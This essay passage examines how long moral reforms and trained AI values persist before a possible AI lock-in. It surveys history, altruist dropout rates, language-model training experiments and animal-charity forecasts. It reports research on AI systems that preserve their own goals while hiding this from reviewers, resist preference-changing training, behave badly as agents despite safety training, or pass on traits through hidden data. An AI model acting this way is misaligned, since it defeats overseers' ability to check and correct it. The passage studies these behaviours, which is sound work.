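The abolition of slavery may be the best example of a deliberate moral reform that lasted. In 1787 a small, mostly Quaker committee in London began to campaign against the British slave trade. They focused on the trade rather than slavery itself because they thought Parliament was more likely to ban the trade. Hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions, and many families stopped buying sugar from slave plantations.

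The British Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in most of the British Empire. The government paid £20 million to slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. Britain used its navy and diplomats to press other countries to give up the trade. Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery in 1888. Almost no government now lets one person legally own another, though millions of people still do forced labour.

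The British law of 1833 has had effects for 193 years, but other abolitions were much less durable. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France didn't abolish it again until 1848. The first French abolition survived in what became Haiti, where formerly enslaved people defeated the army Napoleon sent. The campaigner could find this discouraging, since digital minds might have no way to defend the protections she wins for them.

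Forced labour also returned to Europe long after abolition. During the Second World War, Nazi Germany forced millions of foreign civilians and prisoners to work. This system ended because Germany lost the war, and it could have lasted for decades if Germany had won.

The abolitionists' influence also depends on what would have happened without them. In his 2022 book, MacAskill argues that the end of slavery was far from inevitable. Slavery had existed in many societies for thousands of years, and British planters were still making money from it when the campaign began. The main counterargument is that industrialisation and the spread of wage labour would have ended slavery eventually. Several places also moved against it at about the same time. Vermont's constitution of 1777 banned adult slavery, and Denmark announced a ban on its slave trade in 1792. But these decisions weren't fully independent,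 because similar religious and Enlightenment ideas were spreading in all these places.

Suppose that slavery would have ended everywhere by 1900 without the British campaign. The campaigners would still have spared millions of people decades of bondage. But their influence, in the sense that matters for h, would have ended by 1900, even though abolition has lasted to this day. If MacAskill is right, their influence may still be growing.

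Abolition alone is a poor basis for estimating h, since people study it partly because it lasted. If 1,000 reforms had all taken effect in 1833, each with a half-life of only 20 years, about one would still be in force in 2026, and historians would study that one. With a half-life of 200 years, about half would remain. Abolition's survival is consistent with either half-life, so telling them apart would require counting the reforms that failed.

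### How long committed people stay committed

Some reforms last only as long as somebody is willing to defend them. There is a little evidence on this from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can. One member looked at what had happened to 38 people over about five years:

- Of the 16 who had devoted about half of their income or effort to doing good, nine still did.
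- Of the 22 who had devoted about a tenth, eight still did.

If people drop out at a constant rate, these figures imply half-lives of about six years for the first group and three and a half for the second. The half-life for all 38 people together is a little over four years, though chance alone could easily have moved this estimate to anywhere from three to seven. The sample includes only people the member had stayed in touch with, so the real dropout rate may have been higher. Many who dropped out had been very confident they would stay committed.

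A second informal count was more encouraging. About three-quarters of the 17 students and volunteers who set up the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, in 2011 were still highly dedicated six and a half years later, which implies a half-life of about 16 years. Over roughly the next two years, one more person moved away from the movement and another came back, so people who last through the early years may be much less likely to leave. But a sample of 17 is too small to establish that, and the founders of an organisation are probably unusually committed.

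These numbers measure people's commitment, not their influence. A law can stay in force long after the people who fought for it have lost interest, and a movement can replace members who leave. The data matter most for plans that depend on future effort, such as saving money to spend just before lock-in. Some people argue that a carefully designed charitable fund could keep its annual risk of being lost or diverted from its purpose below 2%, which would give it a half-life of at least 34 years, much longer than that of either group of altruists. Binding rules and well-chosen trustees might make this achievable, but there is little track record to support it.

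### A cautious range for h

The evidence doesn't give a single value for h. The constitutional data come closest, because they include failures, but they measure the lifespan of documents rather than their writers' influence. For a typical law or policy that somebody worked hard to secure, a range of 10 to 100 years seems reasonable, though this is a judgement and no study has estimated it. The low end allows for weak policies and changes that other people would soon have made anyway. The high end allows for provisions that successors copy and attitudes that parents pass on.

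The range leaves a lot of uncertainty about whether influence lasts until lock-in. In the model of a race between erasure and lock-in, if the median time to lock-in is 20 years, an influence that has already taken effect has a 33% chance of lasting when h is 10 and an 83% chance when h is 100. These chances fall to 9% and 50% if the median is 100 years, and rise to 67% and 95% if it is five years.

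A few influences probably last much longer than a century, as abolition has and some local prejudices seem to have. The persistence studies provide only a few hints about how to recognise such influences in advance. Attitudes seem to last longer in towns with few newcomers than in trading or fast-growing cities, and groups from stable climates seem to keep their customs longer than those from changeable ones.

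Both patterns are worrying if AI soon changes society very quickly. Every half-life here comes from a period when technology and institutions changed at roughly human speed. If influences fade because the world changes, rather than because years pass, and AI compresses a century of change into a decade, a 50-year half-life could shrink to five years. Half of the influences that remained when AGI arrived would then disappear within five years.

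On the other hand, legislatures and courts may be too slow to rewrite much during such a short period, so people might design powerful AI systems around whatever laws and company policies already exist. A rule that would normally last 15 years could then still be in force at lock-in because nobody had time to replace it.

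## Experiments on whether values trained into AI models survive

If AI systems eventually enforce permanent rules, the values that developers train into them may matter as much as the rules. The campaigner for digital minds might hope that if a model is trained this year to care about such minds, later models will keep that concern until lock-in. Parts of this hope are easier to test than anything in the historical record, because researchers can choose a value, train it into a model, keep training the model on other things and measure what remains. Since they choose the value in advance, they also see when a value fails to last, which historians tend to miss.

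Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge and many of its habits. Some developers add a shorter stage, midtraining, with more carefully selected text. Fine-tuning then uses much less data to turn the model into an assistant, usually by training it to imitate example answers and then to favour the better of two answers. Developers soon replace the model with a new one, which may be the old one trained further or a model whose parameters start as random numbers. The new model often learns partly from text that older models wrote.

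A value therefore has to survive the later stages of a model's training, pass to the models that replace it, and affect what they do in situations their training didn't cover. It could do any one of these without the others.

### Further training of the same model

Jasmine Brazilek and Miles Tidmarsh work at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that tries to make AI models care about animals and other non-human minds. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 2,500 to 3,000 invented documents. The documents looked like policy memos, research proposals and news articles, and presented animal welfare as something that competent institutions naturally consider. They contained no instructions for the model to care about animals. The researchers trained another copy of the model on questions and compassionate answers about animals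 instead.

To measure the effect, CaML developed a test called ANIMA, which then had 26 questions. One asks for good ways to move a colony of foxes out of a city park. A second AI model marks each answer on up to 13 criteria, such as whether it considers the animals' interests and suggests less harmful options. A model that refuses to discuss the subject scores badly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh then fine-tuned both copies on ordinary instructions and answers unrelated to animals, and tested them again.

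| Unrelated examples after the animal training | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' lead shrank from 36 points to half a point, which could easily be chance. But this doesn't mean that the compassion had disappeared, because ANIMA must partly measure something else, likely skill at answering questions. The copy that learned from questions and answers gained 11 points during training that wasn't about animals, and the original Llama model, with no animal training, went from 10.2% to between 17% and 20% after 5,000 ordinary examples.

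Another, clearer comparison by CaML used a control model trained on the same kind of documents about urban density, a topic with similar political associations. After further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the model trained on documents about animals scored 55.7% and the control scored 44.8%. So the animal documents still had an effect, although they no longer did better than questions and answers.

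These results come from one small model. The document-trained copy's training data included about 27 times as much text about compassion as the other copy's, so the format of the text may not explain its early lead. Brazilek and Tidmarsh haven't yet checked the AI judge's scores against those of human experts.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* to test whether models behave badly partly because they are trained on so much text about AI behaving badly. They pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For two of the models, about 1% of the text came from invented documents in which AI systems behaved well or badly when the stakes were high.

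The test has 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals, or preserve its own goals and hide this from the people checking its work. The invented documents covered situations like those in some of the questions, but Tice and colleagues held back 1,503 others to test whether the effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any fine-tuning.

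| What the model read about AI | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same fine-tuning, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad option 9% of the time on questions with matching documents, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. This difference remained after fine-tuning on hundreds of times as many examples as CaML used.

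More surprisingly, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI acted better after fine-tuning than the model pretrained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. When they added the bad examples only towards the end of pretraining, the harm lasted through fine-tuning. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can tell which actions improve the far future, and in this experiment it was hard to predict whether the examples would help or harm after just one more round of training.

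Brazilek and Tidmarsh point to the order of training to explain why the value lasted so much better in one study than in the other. They added documents to a model that was already an assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues began with models that weren't. This can't be the whole explanation, because Brazilek and Tidmarsh also saw ordinary fine-tuning greatly reduce compassion in an experiment that, by their description, began with a model that wasn't yet an assistant. In that experiment, reinforcement learning, in which another model scored the answers for general helpfulness, did not reduce compassion.

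The quantity of training text may matter more. *Alignment Pretraining* trained its models on about 5.5 billion tokens of invented text, roughly a thousand times as much as CaML used. Developers' later training probably also helps, because some of it is meant to make AI systems behave well. But few developers deliberately train for compassion towards animals, and probably fewer do so for compassion towards digital minds.

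Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a more general reason to expect trained values to fade. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, they argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, because they learned it from much more data. They compare the pretraining data to a stiff spring and the fine-tuning data to a weak spring joined to it, which stretches more when the pair is pulled. In their mathematical model, if the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the fine-tuning data, a little new training damages what the model learned in fine-tuning roughly a thousand times as fast as what it learned in pretraining.

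To test this, they saved three copies of a model at different points in its fine-tuning, and compared how hard it was to train an earlier copy to imitate a later one and the reverse. Training the later copy to imitate the earlier one was easier in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets, although some of the differences were tiny. They also trained models to write positive film reviews, then trained them on a few negative ones. The models with the most training on positive reviews lost their tendency to write them fastest. This effect was stronger in larger models, over a range of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

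These are old, small models, and the film-review experiment trained directly against the earlier lesson, which is a harsher test than training on something unrelated. The losses may also depend on which examples the model is trained on next. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) finds that some new examples cause far more reversion than others, especially those that differ sharply from what the model would have produced. A developer who wanted to keep a value could presumably leave some of those examples out.

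These experiments suggest that values are more likely to survive if they are trained into a model early and with a lot of data, though they may not have to be there from the beginning. When Tice and colleagues added a tenth as many documents in the last 1% of training before fine-tuning, the benefit after fine-tuning was nearly as large. They also note that models sometimes resist training that would change their preferences, which could help both good and bad values survive.

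### From one model to the next

Even if a value survives one model's training, it can be lost when the developer replaces that model a year later. The simplest way to pass on a value is to train the next model on the same documents, but someone has to decide to do that. Values may also pass between models unintentionally, because developers increasingly use one model's output to train another.

Alex Cloud and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can pick up another model's preference from data that never mentions it. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those numbers, and the student often developed the same preference. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in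 a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

In their experiments, the preference passed on only when the teacher and student shared a base model or closely matching behaviour. They also proved that if the student and teacher start with the same parameters, a sufficiently small step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, can't make the student less like the teacher by the measure used to train the teacher. This guarantee doesn't cover models that start with different parameters.

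That experiment covered only one step from teacher to student. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended the chain to ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, had each one continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained words. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, used that copy to produce the next lists, and so on. At each generation they asked the model 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each.

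The three original teachers named the owl every time. The first generation of students did so 55.6% of the time, and the tenth 21.1%. The untreated model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Between the first and tenth generations, the rate halved about every six and a half generations on average. The decline slowed along the way. Each generation kept about 86% of the previous one's rate in the first half of the chain and about 93% in the second half, so ten generations aren't enough to tell whether the preference would eventually vanish or level off.

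A value can also stay inside a model without affecting its answers, so testing only the answers can miss it. When Vo and colleagues removed the default instructions that the models had seen throughout training, the tenth generation of students never named an owl. But its internal activity still differed from the untreated model's in the way typical of teachers that preferred owls. When the researchers took this difference from one tenth-generation student and added it to the untreated model's activity, the untreated model named owls in about 19% of its answers.

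These chains were more favorable to transfer than average, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three for having teachers that reliably produced usable lists of numbers. In a fourth chain, the teacher mostly answered in words, the filter discarded nearly all of its output, and the preference never took hold. Every generation also began from the same original model, which made transfer easier than it would be for a company that pretrains a new one.

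In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested what happens when the teacher and student don't share a starting point. They used very small models from the Pythia family, most with 160 million parameters, and models from the OLMo family. They ran the number experiment many times with different training settings and counted how often a student became more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student was.

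| How teacher and student differ | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different family (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

So a shared starting point isn't necessary, but without it the effect is usually small or absent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no meaningful transfer between larger Qwen and OLMo models. Across six tests with cats, dogs and tigers, the biggest rise was 1.3 percentage points, and four of the six students named the teacher's animal less often than before. The two results are compatible because Tang and colleagues were looking for any settings at which transfer occurs, not measuring its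 usual strength.

Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* claims in its title that it does. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer without LoRA, though in a tiny model. If the effect did depend on LoRA, it would matter less for companies that retrain all of a model's parameters.

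The most troubling result for campaigners comes from *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), which studied models that handle both text and images and found that the student mostly picks up the concept. It made little difference whether the teacher loved or hated cats. If moral concern behaved the same way, a successor could inherit a preoccupation with suffering without any wish to prevent it. The analogy between cats and suffering is weak, but the result shows why a test that only counts mentions of a subject can mislead.

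Ordinary text can convey an attitude as well as a concept. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes experiments that repeatedly fine-tuned models on text openly expressing a trait, restarting from the same base model each time. It reports that all seven traits generally faded or held steady, and that in the rare cases where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. These results count equally against the fear that a slight bias must grow over successive generations and the hope that a little compassion will grow by itself.

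### Behaviour in new situations

Even if a concern for animals survived into the model whose values become locked in, it would help digital minds only if it extended to beings and decisions that nobody had thought of during training.

CaML found some sign that compassion generalises. Its documents never mentioned humans, but the model trained on them showed more compassion towards people than the urban-density control did, for example when a user complained about a homeless person outside their office. The difference remained after fine-tuning. ANIMA includes invented creatures, which are closer to the campaigner's concern than foxes are. One question described a marine biologist who had discovered animals called Klyr and was thinking of removing them from their habitat. The untrained model listed factors to weigh, while the trained one leaned towards protecting the creatures and studying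 them less invasively.

The spread wasn't uniform. The animal-trained model did worse than the control at making practical recommendations, perhaps because it tended not to engage with plans that could hurt animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also made many comparisons without adjusting for how many they made, so some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance.

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) reviews several other benchmarks that put models under more pressure. On SpeciesismBench (2025), the most capable models recognised statements that treat animals' interests as less important because of their species, but rarely condemned them. MANTA (2026) hides an animal welfare issue in an everyday request and follows it with three rounds of argument, to test whether the model raises the issue at all and whether it sticks to its position.

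All these tests score what a model writes. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* points out that they can't show whether a model that expresses concern for animals would act on it when given tools, so its benchmark tests models as agents that carry out tasks. Testing actions matters for lock-in because an AI system that runs a police force or a data centre would affect digital minds mainly through its actions.

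There is evidence that safety training can improve what a model says without improving what it does. In a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, which Brazilek and Tidmarsh discuss, a model had become misaligned across many kinds of task. Standard safety training made it behave well in chat-like conversations, but it still behaved badly on tasks where it worked as an agent, so a developer who checked only the chats would have missed the problem.

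Training on one narrow task can also change behaviour far outside it. Betley and colleagues (2025) named this "emergent misalignment" after finding that models trained on narrowly unsafe data, such as insecure computer code, could become malicious in unrelated ways. Tice and colleagues report that pretraining on stories of well-behaved AI didn't protect against this. So a value that survives millions of ordinary examples might still be lost after a small amount of the wrong training, and the people doing that training might not know they were affecting it.

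### Feedback between models and their users

Models and people also learn from each other, so a value that faded from a model could return through its users, or a popular view could crowd out a rarer one in both. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could entrench false or harmful beliefs. By lock-in they mean that a set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle, which is a looser definition than global value lock-in.

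Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate some quantity. Each person gathers evidence privately, and the AI combines everyone's views and reports the result. People treat the AI's report as independent evidence even though it already includes their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice. The AI then learns from people who have become too confident, and the error goes round again. If λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI, the group is certain to settle on a false belief when

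(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Below that threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth. A group of 100 people crosses the threshold if both kinds of trust are slightly above 0.1, where 1 means trusting the other side's view as much as one's own. Millions of users would seem to cross it more easily, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The four topics, which included population decline and campaign finance, came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. On all four, the simulated people ended up close together near one extreme. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language as well as in equations. But the researchers had instructed the simulated people to trust the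 authority, and gave them no new evidence that might have corrected it. Real people argue with one another, read other sources and ignore advice.

In the observational part of the study, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 users and versions of ChatGPT over roughly a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If models and users were reinforcing each other's views, variety should fall over time, and fall faster whenever a version trained on newer human data replaced an old one.

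Variety fell among users of GPT-4, but on moral, political and religious topics it rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. The evidence about new versions is more consistent. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three updates the researchers could examine. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures of variety pointed downwards, but only two were statistically significant.

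Something else could have changed around the same dates, such as the tasks people brought to each model. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early and recommend randomised experiments. Even firm evidence that variety fell over one year wouldn't show that the change was permanent. If the loop is real, though, it probably hurts unusual moral views the most. Concern for digital minds is still a minority position, and a model that learned mainly from what most users say would be unlikely to repeat it.

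### From weeks of training to years of waiting

Training experiments measure how long a value survives in examples or generations, but a campaigner needs to know this in years. If lock-in came early, in about nine years, and a new generation appeared every six months, a value would have to pass through 18 generations. To have an even chance of surviving all of them, it would need about a 96% chance of surviving each one. The owl preference had a half-life of about six and a half generations, or just over three years at that pace. That is well below the 10 to 100 years that seemed reasonable for laws and policies.

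The comparison is rough because it treats a falling rate of owl-naming as a falling chance of survival. It also leaves out developers, who can train a value back into every new model, whereas nobody in those chains was trying to preserve the preference. The concern for AI welfare in the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude will last as long as the company's policy of keeping it and training on it, however quickly it would fade without that training. Public text might last longer without anyone's help, since a document that stays on the web can enter the pretraining data of many later models, but none of these experiments followed a document through several generations of pretraining.

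The experiments are most informative about this open period, in which developers keep retraining and replacing their models. They give reason to doubt that a value will survive many rounds of training if nobody tries to preserve it. They are much weaker evidence about what happens once lock-in begins. An unprotected preference fading in a 7-billion-parameter model is little evidence about how values would fare in an institution with the safeguards that *AGI and Lock-in* describes. Experiments on such models also can't establish what far more capable systems would do if they controlled the training of their successors.

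It's also unclear which results would hold for the largest models. Ji and colleagues found that larger models reverted more, but they tested none above 7 billion parameters, and Tice and colleagues describe their models as well behind the frontier. Few academic groups can afford to pretrain a large model several times to see whether a value survives. Even Tice and colleagues' small models each took about 20,000 hours of computing on advanced chips.

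A slower test would cost much less. CaML has published the original 26 questions of ANIMA and a newer version with 115. Anyone could ask each new model a company releases the same questions and, after five or ten years, see whether concern for animals had lasted through real changes in staff, training methods and commercial pressure. Unless the developers disclosed how they trained each model, the results wouldn't show whether it had inherited that concern from earlier models or the developers had newly added it.

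## Suffering-reduction work judged by whether it outlasts the AI transition

Charities also have to decide how much of their current work will matter once AI has changed the world. In 2025 the animal charity Anima International put this question to Ben West, who mostly thinks about AI. He answered it with Lizka Vaintrob in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (Vaintrob and West, 2025). They spent about three days on it and describe it as research notes with rough opinions. It applies something like the washing-out objection to existing programmes, but contains no new data.

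### Two eras and a rule

Vaintrob and West divide the future into a "normal(ish)" era, which is today's world with some foreseeable changes, and a "transformed" era, when AI has upended almost everything. They expect little about the world to be the same by about 2035, but they acknowledge that the change could be gradual or that AI progress could stall.

Values could stay open to change long after AI had upended the economy, so the AI transition isn't the same as lock-in. In the model of a race between erasure and lock-in, the half-life of influence, h, suddenly becomes very short during the transition. Most influences disappear then, and those that remain still have to last until lock-in.

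Vaintrob and West propose that charities count any effect beyond the transition as roughly zero unless they have a specific reason to expect it to persist. Their example is a pledge by McDonald's to buy only cage-free eggs. If a charity expects the company to honour the pledge for ten years, it should count only the suffering prevented in those years, because afterwards there may be no McDonald's, and perhaps no eggs or cages.

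Someone could object that the transformed era might contain so many animals that even a tiny chance of helping them outweighs everything else. Vaintrob and West reply that an action's effects in such a strange world are about as likely to be bad as good. Schwitzgebel has a similar doubt about effects a billion years from now, while Vaintrob and West are concerned with the 2030s.

The rule is too strict for some kinds of work. If a cage-free pledge has a 10% chance of surviving the transition and would still help hens afterward, its later effects should get about 10% of their full weight. They should get no weight only if the pledge is equally likely to do comparable harm, and it's hard to see how it would. The argument for ignoring later effects is more convincing for attempts to give AI systems particular moral views, which could easily backfire.

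### From 37 years to nine

Vaintrob and West illustrate their discount with an estimate that Anima International had commissioned earlier. In *Cost-effectiveness of Anima International Poland*, Saulius Šimčikas guessed how quickly corporate animal welfare commitments would stop being relevant, for example because of a catastrophe or because cultured meat had replaced farming. He put the yearly chance of this at 1.5% until 2049, 2.5% until 2150 and 1% after that. On these figures, a commitment has a 69% chance of still being relevant after 25 years and a 50% chance after 37 years.

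Vaintrob and West drew a steeper curve to account for AI, which reduces the median from 37 years to nine. They think it is more realistic than the original, but call it oversimplified and don't strongly endorse it. They also refer to it as a "10% per year" model, but if commitments lost 10% of their remaining relevance every year, the median would be ln 0.5 / ln 0.9, or about 6.6 years, rather than nine.

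The footnote to the nine-year figure links to a calculation but doesn't explain the difference. A median of nine years corresponds to a steady loss of about 7.4% a year, but it would also fit a slower start, such as 1.5% a year for nearly three years and 10% a year after that. This would make sense if AI hardly threatened the commitments at first.

A commitment can stay relevant after the change would have happened anyway, so neither median shows how long a campaign makes a difference. Šimčikas therefore estimates, for each year, how many more of a company's hens are cage-free than if nobody had campaigned professionally. This gap shrinks over time, mainly because the European Union might ban cages, with a deadline in about 2055. He multiplies each year's gap by the chance that the commitment is still relevant, then sums the results to get 26 years of impact.

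A simplified version shows how much the AI discount matters. Suppose a commitment makes its full difference for 30 years, after which a legal ban would have achieved the same thing. The expected benefit is about 24 years with Šimčikas's curve and about 12 with a steady loss of 7.4% a year. The median falls by three quarters but the benefit only by half, because the commitment would have made no difference after year 30 anyway.

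Assessors' estimates differed by more than this even before anyone adjusted for AI. According to Šimčikas, one charity evaluator's assumptions about cage-free work in Turkey amount to 14.3 years of impact, but he would have chosen perhaps 40. Another organisation's figures for the Middle East amount to 8.8 years.

The discount also changes which programmes look best. Šimčikas guesses that blocking a new chicken farm reduces production by only about one farm-year, because someone will soon build another to meet demand. The AI discount barely reduces such a short benefit. In the comments on Vaintrob and West's review, Vasco Grilo makes a similar calculation for the Shrimp Welfare Project, which gives producers equipment to stun shrimp before slaughter. He estimates that a donation takes about 1.6 years to have an effect, which then lasts ten years. If only the first five years after the donation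 counted, about a third of the benefit would remain. With a ten-year cutoff, 84% would.

This advice is useful for a donor who wants to help animals before the transition, but not for a campaigner who wants to prevent astronomical suffering, because work with quick but temporary effects does nothing to prevent it.

### What might survive

Lewis Bollard, who runs a grant programme for farm animal welfare, questioned the rule in the comments on the review. He sorted the possible worlds of 2050 into six classes and asked whether the McDonald's pledge would still matter in each. Michael Dickens, another commenter, replied with rough probabilities.

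| World in 2050 | Does the pledge still matter? | Dickens's probability |
|---|---|---|
| No physical humans remain | No | 65% |
| People eat very different food | No | 15% |
| People eat similar food but no longer want McDonald's | No | Low |
| The world changes radically but McDonald's survives | Perhaps | Low |
| AGI changes the world about as much as the internet did | Yes | Close to zero |
| Nobody has built AGI | Yes | 15% |

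Bollard didn't think the first three classes were obviously more likely than the last three, which suggests very roughly a 50% chance that the pledge still matters. Dickens's figures imply 15% to 20%, which is close to the 15% that a steady decline with a nine-year median gives for 2050 and far below the 69% on Šimčikas's original curve.

Much of the gap between Bollard and Dickens comes from the chance of extinction. Dickens's 65% for the first class includes a 50% chance that everyone dies. If humanity survives, his figures imply at least a 30% chance that the pledge still matters, and nearly all of that chance comes from worlds without AGI.

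West replied to Bollard that even the familiar-looking worlds would probably be stranger than they sound. Companies already feel justified in dropping cage-free pledges when egg prices rise by about 40%, and replacing all their workers with machines would give them a much better excuse. He also expects that a world able to run McDonald's without people would soon find something more profitable than cages, and possibly even crueller. Michael St Jules added that people could become so rich that they would pay for cage-free eggs without any campaign, in which case the pledge would survive but no longer make a difference.

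Some animal advocates think that either AI progress will stop or superintelligence will transform everything, so they rule out intermediate scenarios, such as a world with transformative AI and ordinary factory farms. They criticise colleagues who expect AGI to make cultured meat cheap while farm lobbies keep getting it banned. AGI would be able to do the work of lobbyists, campaigners and officials as well as food scientists, and these advocates see no obvious reason why the political forces of 2026 would still have any power.

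This is a good objection to forecasts in which AI transforms one industry and leaves the rest of society unchanged. But some results of today's politics could survive even if the political forces that produced them fade. For example, if officials built AI-enforced institutions around existing laws, those laws could outlast the lobbies behind them.

Other advocates worry that the transition will preserve today's attitudes rather than sweep them away. They think concern for farmed animals could eventually win, but only over several generations, because people rarely give up the food they grew up with. When one university dining hall offered a close plant-based imitation of beef at the same price, students' beef consumption hardly fell. The shift in attitudes may never finish if medicine keeps today's meat-eaters alive indefinitely, or if a government uses AI to make its control permanent. Such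 a government would need only very thorough surveillance and a preference for keeping things as they are, not superintelligence.

On this view, a campaign must reach its goal before transformative AI arrives, and the goal must be one that transformative AI is unlikely to bring about anyway. Teaching high-school students about animal welfare might not help in time, because the students would start their careers too late. If a reform would also make farms more profitable, transformative AI might bring it about without a campaign.

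St Jules and Dickens disagreed about which worry is more realistic. Dickens expects life ten years after transformative AI to be as unfamiliar to us as McDonald's would be to a medieval peasant. St Jules pointed out that if humanity survives, most of the same people will still be alive, and he thinks values change mainly because new generations replace old ones. Both could be right, since companies and technologies can vanish much faster than people change their minds. It may therefore be safer to influence the attitudes of people who will hold power than a particular company's policy, although attitudes take longer to change.

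### Four kinds of work compared

The table compares four ways of trying to reduce future suffering. The lead times are rough judgements, except those for corporate reform, which are based on actual programmes.

| Work | Lead time | Route through lock-in | Main point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate and legal reform for animals | About 18 months to seven years | Designers of AI-enforced institutions copy existing law | The practice it regulates disappears |
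| Shaping AI values | Months for one model, years for later ones | Developers carry the values into the systems that end up with power | Retraining or competition removes the values |
| Legal protection for digital minds | Probably a decade or more | The protection is in force when AI systems start enforcing the law | The law comes too late or protects the wrong things |
| Work against s-risks from conflict or malevolent rulers | Unknown, perhaps a few years once designs are clear | It directly affects which systems or people make values permanent | It relies on a wrong prediction about those systems or people |

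### Corporate and legal reform

A typical Polish company that promised in 2018 to stop using eggs from caged hens had until 2025 to do it, according to Šimčikas. That seven-year wait is a serious drawback if the AI transition is less than a decade away.

Once in place, a reform may outlast the pledge behind it. At a poultry trade show in Atlanta, nearly all the makers of hen housing told a writer for Open Philanthropy that they had stopped selling new cages in North America and Europe. A company that wanted to abandon its pledge might therefore have trouble finding suppliers with new cages.

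Some laws also last a long time. One commenter on Šimčikas's estimate cites a study of more than 800 policies that American states put to close referendums after 1900. Policies that narrowly passed should have had similar support to those that narrowly failed, so comparing them shows how much difference the vote made. Passing made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force, even 100 years later.

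If the difference started at 100 points and shrank at a steady rate, this would mean a half-life of at least 75 years, near the top of the 10 to 100 years that seemed reasonable for laws and policies. This estimate is better evidence about h than the lifespan of constitutions, because it accounts for changes that would have happened anyway. But it covers American state laws in a century without AGI, and a law can stay in force without continuing to achieve its purpose. Šimčikas replied that he worried much less about Poland repealing a ban on fur farming than about the farms moving to other countries.

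A more basic problem with farming reforms is that farmed animals may no longer exist in the far future. Vaintrob and West expect some new technology to replace them, as tractors replaced oxen. Even a perfectly enforced rule about hen cages would then protect no hens. Vaintrob and West think animals would survive mainly where people are sentimental about them, so wild animals might account for most of the remaining animal suffering.

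One important exception is that a law could keep a harmful practice going after the reason for it has gone. They consider this the most promising area for further research. For example, the US Department of Agriculture has instructions to buy surplus farm products, so farming animals can bring in money even if nobody wants the meat. If AI systems enforced a rule like this permanently, factory farming could continue without any consumers. An international agreement that protected "historical practices" might have a similar effect.

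Preventing such a law passes their test because there is a specific reason to expect the effects to last. Vaintrob and West found no concrete opportunities of this kind, though they spent little time looking, and they don't yet recommend putting large amounts of money into the area.

### Shaping AI values

Changing the values of a current AI model can be quick. An advocate could persuade a company to write "sentient beings" instead of "humans" in the document that guides its model's training, or publish a test that developers use to improve their models. It is harder to get the change into the much more powerful later systems that might enforce permanent rules.

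Vaintrob and West describe two ways a change to one model could carry over to later ones. Developers might keep using similar documents and tests out of inertia, or train later models on text that earlier ones wrote. Vaintrob and West consider both fragile, and the experiments on retraining also suggest this. A company might use a completely different training method, or remove the change because it annoys customers, who may not want a lecture on calves when they ask how to cook veal. A binding commitment from the developer would probably last longer than a change to one model's instructions.

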